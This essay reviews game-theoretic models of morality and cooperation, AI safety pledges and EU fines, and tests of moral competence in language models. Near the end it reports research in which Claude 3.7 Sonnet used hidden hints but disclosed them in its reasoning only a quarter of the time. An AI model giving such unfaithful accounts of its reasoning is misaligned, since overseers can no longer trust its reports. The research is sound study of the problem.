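On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reports in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. In the race model, when a pledge carries no sanctions, a team can sign it and then develop unsafely against a rival that keeps its word. An auditor could expose such a breach, but this would deter companies only if they lost something by being exposed. The accord could therefore be more effective than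 the model implies if customers, investors or employees punish companies that break it. In the models of auditing, outside auditors are diligent only if their income depends on it, which is doubtful if companies can choose lenient ones.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission caught half of all violations, a 3% fine would deter a company only if the violation saved it less than 1.5% of turnover. In a short race, even the maximum fine may have little effect. Han and colleagues found that their results held when unsafe teams risked losing all their earnings in a round, because the final prize was so much larger. The Commission could affect the prize itself, because it can also ask a provider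 to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing.

The EU's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, fall mainly on companies that supply or use systems for those purposes. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU therefore currently has rules for companies that develop general-purpose models but has delayed many of the rules for companies that adapt them. This is the reverse of the arrangement that backfires in the *PNAS* model.

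### The missing measurements

The advice from the race model depends first on how much faster unsafe development is. The limits of the dilemma zone in a short race are:

| Speed advantage s | Lower limit | Upper limit, two teams | Upper limit, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% | 94% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% | 96% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 97% |

The value s = 1.5 is only an example. If safety testing took one month of a six-month development cycle, a company that skipped it would be 1.2 times as fast, and the zone would begin at 17%. Researchers could measure s if they had access to companies' records. They would also have to decide which work counts as safety work, since some testing improves the product and might save time.

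The probability of disaster is much harder to measure. A low accident rate among current systems is weak evidence that more capable ones will be safe, and a developer's private loss may be a small part of the total harm. Han and colleagues refer to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. People can't easily predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to control.

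Nobody has measured the size of the prize relative to ordinary earnings either, although it determines whether the short or the long race applies. The two races can require opposite policies at the same level of risk. With s = 1.5, a disaster probability of 40% and no monitoring, safety is collectively better in the short race but worse in the long one. Companies may also disagree about which race they are in, and one that believes the prize is near will behave as if the race were short.

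The models of regulation also need other numbers, including the cost of a competent inspection, the share of violations that inspectors find and the effort users must make to check a system. These are easier to obtain than the probability of disaster. Researchers could plant known faults in test systems and record how often auditors find them and at what cost. That would show whether a proposed fine, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds the savings from unsafe development. A government could use the answer without knowing the probability of disaster.

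## Does a result about what evolves show what is right?

The models of AI regulation define social welfare as the developers' average payoff, a moral choice made before any simulation runs. All the group's legal proposals depend on such choices. A simulation can show that a practice sustains cooperation among agents with certain payoffs. Whether people should adopt the practice also depends on what the cooperation achieves and whom it affects.

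### The case for looking at what evolves

Pereira and colleagues look to what evolves because they distrust fixed moral theories and popular moral opinion. They write that "consensus is not a reliable criterion for discerning the right thing to do". In a slave-owning society, for example, a program that copied people's usual judgements might have approved of slavery. The group instead studies practices that most moral systems value, such as keeping promises, apologising and forgiving. If simulations show that these practices sustain cooperation, the group expects the conclusion to hold "regardless of cultural specificities".

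This should appeal to legislators, because citizens who disagree about religion or moral philosophy still need contract law, and most of them gain if people keep their agreements.

The argument is weaker on what counts as a mistake. Pereira and colleagues worry that popular verdicts may perpetuate "evolutionarily sub-optimal decisions". But slavery was wrong whether or not slave-owning societies did well. O'Connor similarly lists favouring one's own group among the traits that shape moral behaviour, "even if we might not want it to", and explaining how this favouritism evolved does not justify it.

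David Hume complained in 1740 that moral writers move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The finding that populations cooperate more when they make agreements does not imply that people ought to make agreements, unless one adds that this cooperation is good. Pereira's group could add that premise and argue that people who want the benefits of cooperation have a reason to support the practices that sustain it. That position is respectable, but the simulations support only the part about what sustains cooperation.

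Defenders of evolutionary game theory models of morality often do not claim that the models show what is right. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, calls the models descriptive because they try to explain what people already regard as moral.

### Stable but unfair

A simple bargaining game shows that a stable outcome can be unjust. Two players each ask for a third, a half or two thirds of a cake. If their requests add up to more than the whole cake, both get nothing. Brian Skyrms used this game to explain why people find equal shares fair. Everyone asking for half is stable, but so is an even mixture of modest players, who ask for a third, and greedy players, who ask for two thirds.

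In that mixture, a modest player always gets a third of the cake. A greedy player gets two thirds from modest partners and nothing from greedy ones, and so also averages a third. A newcomer who asks for half succeeds only with modest partners and averages a quarter, so fair play cannot spread. On average, a third of the cake goes to nobody.

Skyrms found that the mixture almost disappears if players of every type are somewhat more likely to meet their own type. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, object that greedy players have no reason to seek each other out and would do better to avoid each other. Applying their formulas to a very large population, with a tendency of 0.2 to seek or avoid one's own type, gives these average shares of the cake:

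| Who seeks or avoids their own type | Modest and greedy players get | A fair newcomer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| All types seek their own | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Only fair players seek their own | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Fair players seek their own, greedy players avoid theirs | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Fair players can invade the mixture only in the second case. In the simulations by D'Arms and colleagues, the range of starting points that led to the unfair mixture was about 67% larger in the fourth case than in the third. It grew by another 13% when players had to give up some payoff to be choosy.

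*Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* replies to this criticism with a spatial model, and Volkov reports that fair division is also likely to evolve on networks. The dispute matters for explaining why people share equally, but it does not affect whether equal sharing is fair. Both sides assumed that it is before they ran their models, and the mixture of greedy and modest strategies would still be unfair if it evolved nine times out of ten.

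Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as it does in gangs and cartels. Pereira and colleagues come close to conceding this when they describe how suspects who meet repeatedly can develop "honour amongst thieves" and mention organised crime as a setting where defectors punish cooperators. A modeller can reasonably respond by including the victims, such as a cartel's customers, in the model, but must then decide who belongs in the population, which is itself a moral question.

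### Is morality only cooperation?

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. In 2019 he and two colleagues searched records of 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. People considered the behaviour good in 961 of the 962 judgements the researchers found.

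This supports the group's claim that very different cultures share some moral values. But the researchers searched only for cooperative behaviour, so they could not show that morality contains nothing else. And wide approval does not make a practice right. Deference to superiors, for example, has also kept people obedient to unjust rulers.

O'Connor gives the example of incest taboos, which probably reflect an aversion that evolved because inbreeding spreads harmful mutations. These taboos solve a social problem, but not one that a game represents well. In *Mysteries of morality*, DeScioli and Kurzban (2009) write that evolutionary theorists have concentrated on altruism and conscience and neglected condemnation. A theory of why people cooperate does not automatically explain why they judge and punish wrongs that did not affect them.

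The games also leave out duties to those who can give nothing back, such as animals, future generations and some people with severe disabilities. In the donation game, an agent loses c each time it helps a partner that can never return the help. Imitation therefore eliminates this kind of help unless something else rewards it. David Gauthier accepted a similar consequence for his own theory, which bases morality on mutual advantage. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside such a morality.

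Reputation is a partial solution. If people prefer partners who are kind to the helpless, kindness can benefit those who show it. But this benefit depends on others finding out, and most people think a nurse should treat an unconscious patient well even when nobody is watching.

### What could have evolved and what did

Philosophers of science use the term "how-possibly explanation" for an account of how something could have come about. Such an explanation of guilt rebuts the claim that guilt could never have evolved because people who feel it lose out. It doesn't show that guilt did evolve that way.

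D'Arms and colleagues propose three tests for claims that go further:

- The situation in the model must have been common in the human past.
- The result must survive changes in the starting point and other assumptions.
- The result must not depend on one particular mechanism, such as genes rather than learning.

D'Arms and colleagues illustrate the first test with the trenches of the First World War, where soldiers on opposing sides often avoided shooting to kill. Robert Axelrod described this as tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. D'Arms and colleagues reply that soldiers gained nothing by shooting first, so they had no temptation to defect and may not have faced a prisoner's dilemma.

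The group's models also do poorly on these tests. Nobody has shown that early humans often faced dilemmas in which making an agreement used up less than two thirds of what each person gained by cooperating, as the commitment model requires. The threshold game fails the third test because imitators mostly end up withholding, while counterfactual thinkers mostly contribute.

A further objection is that the models may explain cooperative behaviour without explaining the moral concepts that surround it. According to Volkov, the philosopher Philip Kitcher wanted an account of this "superstructure" of concepts. Justin D'Arms objected that if people share equally because greed leaves them with less, they have no need to feel guilty about taking more than half.

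Volkov answers that morality lies in motives rather than actions. His simulation has 200 agents who play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Some have a simple form of anger, which makes them suffer when a partner defects and may lead them to give up payoff to punish the defection. In some runs the whole population acquired this emotion, although some agents still defected. Volkov calls such a population completely moral and admits that the model is far too simple to represent human anger. The group's guilt-prone agents who never reform also have the emotion without the good behaviour. Volkov's reply helps to explain how moral motives might spread, but he uses "moral" to mean having moral emotions, so a population of angry defectors could be moral in that sense without behaving well.

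O'Connor defends a more modest approach, in which researchers use models and psychological evidence to correct each other. The economist Robert Frank suggested that guilt evolved as a sign of good character that is hard to fake. This works in a model if partners can see who feels guilty. The model is coherent, but evidence from outside it shows that it fits people badly, because guilt has no characteristic facial expression. O'Connor therefore gives more weight to models in which guilt leads people to offer apologies that require some sacrifice.

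### From payoffs to law

Legislators need to know what a rule would do now and whether that would be good, not how the practice of promising began. Judging whether the effect would be good can reverse a recommendation based on a model.

Suppose two hospitals are the only employers of nurses in a town, and each can recruit the other's nurses by offering higher pay. If neither does, each gains 3. If both do, each gains 2. If only one does, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, equivalent to the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 after adding 2 to every payoff. The commitment model therefore supports letting the hospitals make an enforceable agreement not to recruit each other's nurses.

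Now include the nurses. Suppose that competition raises their pay and also lets them move to jobs that suit them better, so they gain more than the hospitals lose:

| | Hospitals together | Nurses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hospital recruits | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| One recruits | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Both recruit | 4 | 3 | 7 |

If the nurses' gains count as much as the hospitals' gains, the best outcome is for both hospitals to recruit, and courts should refuse to enforce the agreement. With these numbers, it is better for both to recruit than to keep the agreement whenever a gain to the nurses counts for more than two thirds as much as an equal gain to the hospitals. We cannot learn from a simulation how much the nurses' gains should count.

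Competition law often protects the workers in such cases. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included an agreement not to hire each other's employees. The group's own work contains a similar reversal. Two suspects cooperate by staying silent in its prisoner's dilemma, but by confessing in its proposal for joint plea bargains.

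Counting everyone's payoffs would still leave out rights. If fining the parents of fugitives made more fugitives return to court, the total payoff might rise, but the law would punish people who had done nothing wrong. A modeller could subtract something for this injustice, but the amount would depend on their own view of how much rights matter. Due process raises the same problem, because people are entitled to answer an accusation even though a hearing takes time and money and may seldom change the result.

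Legitimacy is also missing, since a penalty can have the same payoffs whether an elected parliament passes it or a dictator imposes it. Tom Tyler reported in 1990 that people in Chicago were more likely to obey the law if they regarded the authorities as legitimate. A model could include this effect, but legitimacy would then count only for the obedience it produces, and a government that merely appeared legitimate would do just as well.

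Models are more useful to legislators as a warning that a rule may fail. For example, the model in which regulators lack a reason to enforce the rules shows why larger fines might achieve nothing, which is worth knowing whatever one thinks the law should aim for.

### The reception of the group's book

In their 2020 book, Pereira and Lopes draw conclusions about society from simulations more freely. They warn of a new feudalism in which one caste controls automated production and everyone else depends on it, and they call for a new social contract. White (2020), in *Pereira book review*, welcomes the book and compares AI to a telescope that could show a society where its choices lead. But he notes that the book contains little about the programs. It mostly takes their results as given, so readers who want to judge the step from model to society have to consult the technical articles.

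White mainly criticises the book for overlooking religion as a technology that people made to direct a community towards a common good. He also summarises its view of morality as doing the right things, such as producing the greatest good for the greatest number. If this summary is correct, the book relies on a principle from established moral theory, although the group later argued that such theories can worsen injustice.

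One of the book's prefaces is more cautious. In it, João Caraça quotes his father, who wrote in 1939 that the evils of machines lie in the unequal distribution of their benefits. His father considered this a question of social morality that technicians could not settle.

### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

Researchers disagree about whether anyone should build artificial moral agents, machines that make moral decisions themselves, even if the group's results could help engineers design them. In 2019 Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins found the usual reasons for building them unconvincing, including preventing harm, earning public trust and understanding morality better. They argued that companies should not develop these machines for sale until someone offers better reasons.

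Their argument is persuasive for many products. A lawnmower that stops when a child approaches needs a reliable sensor, and calling this a moral capacity could make people trust it too much. The argument is weaker against the group's simulations, which researchers can use to study morality without selling a product as a moral agent.

Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied in 2021 that machines with a role in people's social lives will need moral skills. They would rather ask which kinds of moral agent are appropriate for which settings and purposes than accept or reject them all.

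EthEl is a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. Its designers decided in advance that it should report a refusal, and a hospital can examine that rule. A machine needs moral judgement more where its designers cannot foresee the cases, but strategies that succeed in games of cooperation may be a poor guide there too. A patient who refuses medicine may have a right to do so, and is not defecting as a player in such a game would be.

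## Which parts of moral reasoning cannot yet be formalised?

Programs can work out what follows from moral rules once someone has settled the facts, the options and the principles. People still do most of that work. Faster computers would let a program compare more options, but would not settle what counts as a broken promise or which moral theory is right. Language models answer such questions in ordinary words, but it is hard to establish why they give those answers.

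### Agents that reason and evolve

The agents in the group's population models follow fixed strategies, and each of its logic programs reasons alone. Pereira and Saptawijaya call it a fundamental question whether findings about individuals who think and learn in groups also hold for evolving populations. For certain learning methods, researchers have identified a broad class of situations where such findings hold in evolving populations too. It is not yet known which cognitive abilities this result extends to.

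*Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) models the evolution of simple reasoning in the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take most of a growing sum or to pass. Suppose the sum starts at 10 and doubles with each pass, and whoever takes it gets 80% while the other player gets the rest. Ann can take 8 now. If she passes and Ben takes, she gets 4, but if he passes too, she can take 32. Passing is therefore better for Ann on average if the chance that Ben will pass is more than one in seven. But if both players reasoned perfectly, Ann would take immediately, because taking is the better choice at the last step, so the other player should take one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

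A summary in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agents that reason at different levels, each working out a best response to what it expects the other to do. Lenaerts and colleagues found that limited reasoning evolved, provided agents sometimes made reasoning errors and later gains were tempting enough.

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, gave their agents a richer picture of other minds. Their "Bayesian Reciprocator" chooses the action with the highest value of

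own payoff + (probability that the partner is also a Reciprocator) × (partner's payoff)

If the Reciprocator can give up 1 so that its partner gains 3, it does so when that probability is above one third. The probability starts at one half, so the Reciprocator gives at first. If a new partner then refuses to give for no apparent reason, the probability falls below 5%, assuming the 2.5% error rate in the simulations, and the Reciprocator stops giving. If the partner refuses after the Reciprocator itself has refused, the probability falls much less because the refusal may be retaliation, a distinction that tit-for-tat does not make.

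Reciprocators became the most common type once the same players met at least three times, even though the payoffs changed at every meeting. They also did better than tit-for-tat and other well-known strategies in most versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When players met only once and had to judge each other by watching, selfish players won if observers made mistakes at least 7.5% of the time.

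This model comes close to joining the two realms, but its agents reason only about whom to help. They can't assess whether a harm was a means to an end or whether a promise still binds them. They also value only agents of their own type. If a Reciprocator is certain that its partner helps everyone unconditionally, it gives that partner nothing, much as the intention recognisers exploited unconditional cooperators.

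The researchers also wrote each moral type by hand, and evolution changes only how common it is. The same is true of the moral types in Zhou and colleagues' language-model simulation of hunter-gatherers. The simulated agents reason at length, but a final step checks every plan against the agent's assigned moral type, so their reasoning cannot change that type.

Researchers would make a real advance if they built a population of agents that can revise their own rules, for example by adding an exception to a ban on causing harm, and pass the revised rules on. They would have to show that these agents do better than agents with fixed strategies in games that neither group was designed for, even when reasoning lowers the payoff of the agents that use it.

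### The cost of finding the best action

Richer reasoning also takes more computation. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how fast the computation grows as a moral problem gets larger. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as its square.

Take an agent that wants the plan with the best consequences, and suppose it can learn instantly how good any plan would be. Actions can interact, as when two medicines help separately but are dangerous together, so the agent can't just judge each action by itself. To be sure of finding the best plan, it has to check every combination. With n possible actions there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, and many more plans if the order of the actions matters:

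| Possible actions | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9.9 million |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 6.6 billion billion |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | over 10³² |

A computer that checked a billion plans per second would need 13 days for 50 actions and about 37 years for 60. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years, apparently by mistake.) If the order of the actions matters, 20 actions would take about 210 years.

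Real agents also have to predict the consequences of their actions, which is intractable in general. If an agent sees only part of its surroundings and has to plan indefinitely far ahead, no algorithm can always find the best plan. Theories based on rules or character have similar problems. For one logic of obligation and action, no algorithm can always tell whether a set of statements is consistent. Stenseke links virtue ethics to learning from experience, and finding the best rule from unreliable examples can also be intractable. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

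That conclusion is less damaging than it sounds, because it applies only to finding the best possible answer in the hardest cases. An agent that chooses at most two of 30 possible actions has only 465 combinations to check, or 900 if order matters. The group's trolley programs avoid the problem because they consider only a few options. People don't find the best plan either, and negligence law requires only reasonable care.

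Anyone who settles for a good enough plan needs a standard for what is good enough. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best solution is worth 100 and the best approximation only 50. We can prove the size of that gap mathematically, but not whether it is acceptable. For a self-driving ambulance, progress would mean a method that always finds a plan within a known distance of the best one in the seconds available, and an argument that patients should accept the difference.

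### Conflicting principles and moral uncertainty

Principles can conflict even when a program has only two options to compare. An early program, Jeremy, avoided such conflicts by using a single principle, adding up the pleasure and displeasure an action would cause and allowing for intensity, duration and probability. EthEl and a related medical adviser, MedEthEx, were instead based on the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that we have several duties, none of which always prevails. MedEthEx learned how to balance these duties from cases on which ethicists agreed, such as whether to challenge a patient who refuses treatment. It cannot learn this way from cases on which ethicists disagree, though a doctor may most want advice on those.

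The group's trolley programs rank the ban on intentional killing above the number of deaths, so under the footbridge program Ian would let the trolley kill a million people rather than push one man. Some philosophers would accept that, but many would say that such a ban can be broken when enough lives are at stake.

An agent may also be unsure which theory is right. In the loop case, the doctrine of triple effect permits diverting the trolley and the doctrine of double effect forbids it. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that when theories measure value on a common scale, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose that an agent is 60% confident in triple effect, on which diverting saves a net four lives, and 40% confident in double effect, on which diverting is as bad as x deaths. The expected value of diverting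 is

0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × x

This is positive if x is below 6 and negative if it is above. Neither doctrine supplies a value for x.

Where theories have no common scale, MacAskill and his co-authors suggest rescaling each one so that its values vary equally across the options. With only two options, the agent then always follows the theory it considers more likely, however serious a wrong that would be if the other theory were true. A better method would account for that seriousness without making the verdict depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Until someone finds one, a program could at least report that its advice changes at x = 6, so that the user can see what the disagreement is about.

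### What counts as a broken promise?

A modeller has to decide what counts as a harm, a promise or a mistake before running a model. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the same difficulty in law with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart called this the "open texture" of legal language. A programmer can write exceptions for foreseen cases, but open texture also concerns cases that nobody foresaw.

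Suppose a supplier promises to deliver within a reasonable time and, after a flood, delivers three weeks late. In the commitment model, the modeller must classify this as cooperation or defection, which settles whether the supplier owes compensation. The apology models also assume that both players know who defected, but a supplier who thinks three weeks was reasonable sees nothing to apologise for. If two parties each perform once per round and disagree about one performance in twenty, they have only a 36% chance of completing ten rounds without a dispute. Random mistakes don't represent these disagreements well, because the parties may have the same disagreement after every flood.

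Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, describe how judges must interpret vague language and rule even when the law is unclear. Statutes may use general clauses such as "reasonableness", or apply parts of another law "where applicable", which leaves the judge to decide which parts fit. An AI system that searches legal sources before answering can find the relevant provisions, and a group of AI agents can split up the question, but someone or something still has to interpret the words. Linna and Linna conclude that these techniques solve some narrow problems but not those that require discretion and transparent reasons.

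They base this on an analysis of what judges must do, not on tests of any system, so their paper can't show how often a current language model would misread a vague clause. Their point about reasons is stronger, since even if a system usually reached the right result, the losing party would still need to know why it lost in order to appeal.

Researchers could test both points by giving a system and several judges the same new disputes to decide under a vague clause. Other judges could then rate the reasons without knowing who wrote them. A good system would also recognise the disputes on which the judges split. Evolutionary modellers could more simply rerun a model under each plausible description of the conduct to see whether their policy advice changes.

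### Moral rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that bring more reward. Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi gave such agents rewards based on moral theories in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Pairs of agents learned by playing repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Some agents gained reward based on the total payoff, some lost reward for defecting against a cooperator, and others gained reward for equality or kindness.

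The payoffs from the earlier example of the two hospitals show what some of these rewards encourage. Here equality is 1 minus the difference between the two payoffs divided by their sum:

| Outcome | Learner's payoff | Total payoff | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Only the learner cooperates | 1 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Only the learner defects | 4 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Both defect | 2 | 4 | 1 |

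An agent rewarded for the total payoff gains 1 by cooperating whatever its partner does, so a constant defector can exploit it forever. An agent rewarded for equality does best by matching its partner, and gets the same reward whether both cooperate or both defect. A designer who wanted fairness could end up with two agents that treat each other equally badly.

These agents keep acting morally even when it lowers their payoff, because they learn from the moral reward instead. The evolutionary models are meant to explain how such a motive could spread, whereas here the designer supplies it. Rewards based on equality or total payoff also require an agent to know what its partner earned. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) looks for ways to obtain cooperation without that information.

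In 2025, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used moral rewards to train a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model could unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of what it learned carried over to other simple games. The next step would be to show that this learning also carries over to situations described in ordinary language, where no option is labelled as cooperation.

Stenseke doubts that learning systems can produce new moral insight, because the designer must first decide how to measure success. The designer does choose the goal, but training can reveal that a goal, such as the reward for equality, has consequences its designer would reject.

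### Testing moral competence in language models

Unlike a logic program's rules, a language model's moral reasoning is not written down for people to inspect. Researchers therefore distinguish moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for morally relevant reasons). In a *Nature* paper, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argue that existing tests don't establish competence (described in UAB Reporter, 2026). A model's training data may include the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, and a small change in a question's format can reverse the model's answer. The researchers recommend testing models on unfamiliar cases and varying one detail at a time. For example, a model's judgement of a lie should depend on whether the lie is part of a surprise party, but not on the day of the week someone tells it.

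Several proposed tests assess a model's moral reasoning as well as its verdict. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them, connects them to moral reasons, reaches a coherent judgement and recognises when it needs more information. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) also evaluates the reasoning process and allows for more than one moral outlook.

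Recent papers disagree about the moral competence of language models. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added morally irrelevant noise to cases and asked eight models to list the relevant features. The noise changed how many features the models listed but had little effect on the features' meaning, and the paper's conclusion is optimistic. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. It proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead of comparing models with people.

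A competent model's answers must remain stable under noise, but stability is not enough, since a model that always listed the same features would pass a stability test. A convincing test would also change facts that matter and check that the answer changes with them.

Asking the model for its reasons isn't enough either. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. Researchers can check a stated reason much as a court applies the but-for test. If a model's stated reason for condemning a lie is that it hurt someone, they can remove the harm from the story, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the model still condemns it. If it does, the harm may not have been the reason, although a second sufficient reason could also explain the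 result, as with the two fires.
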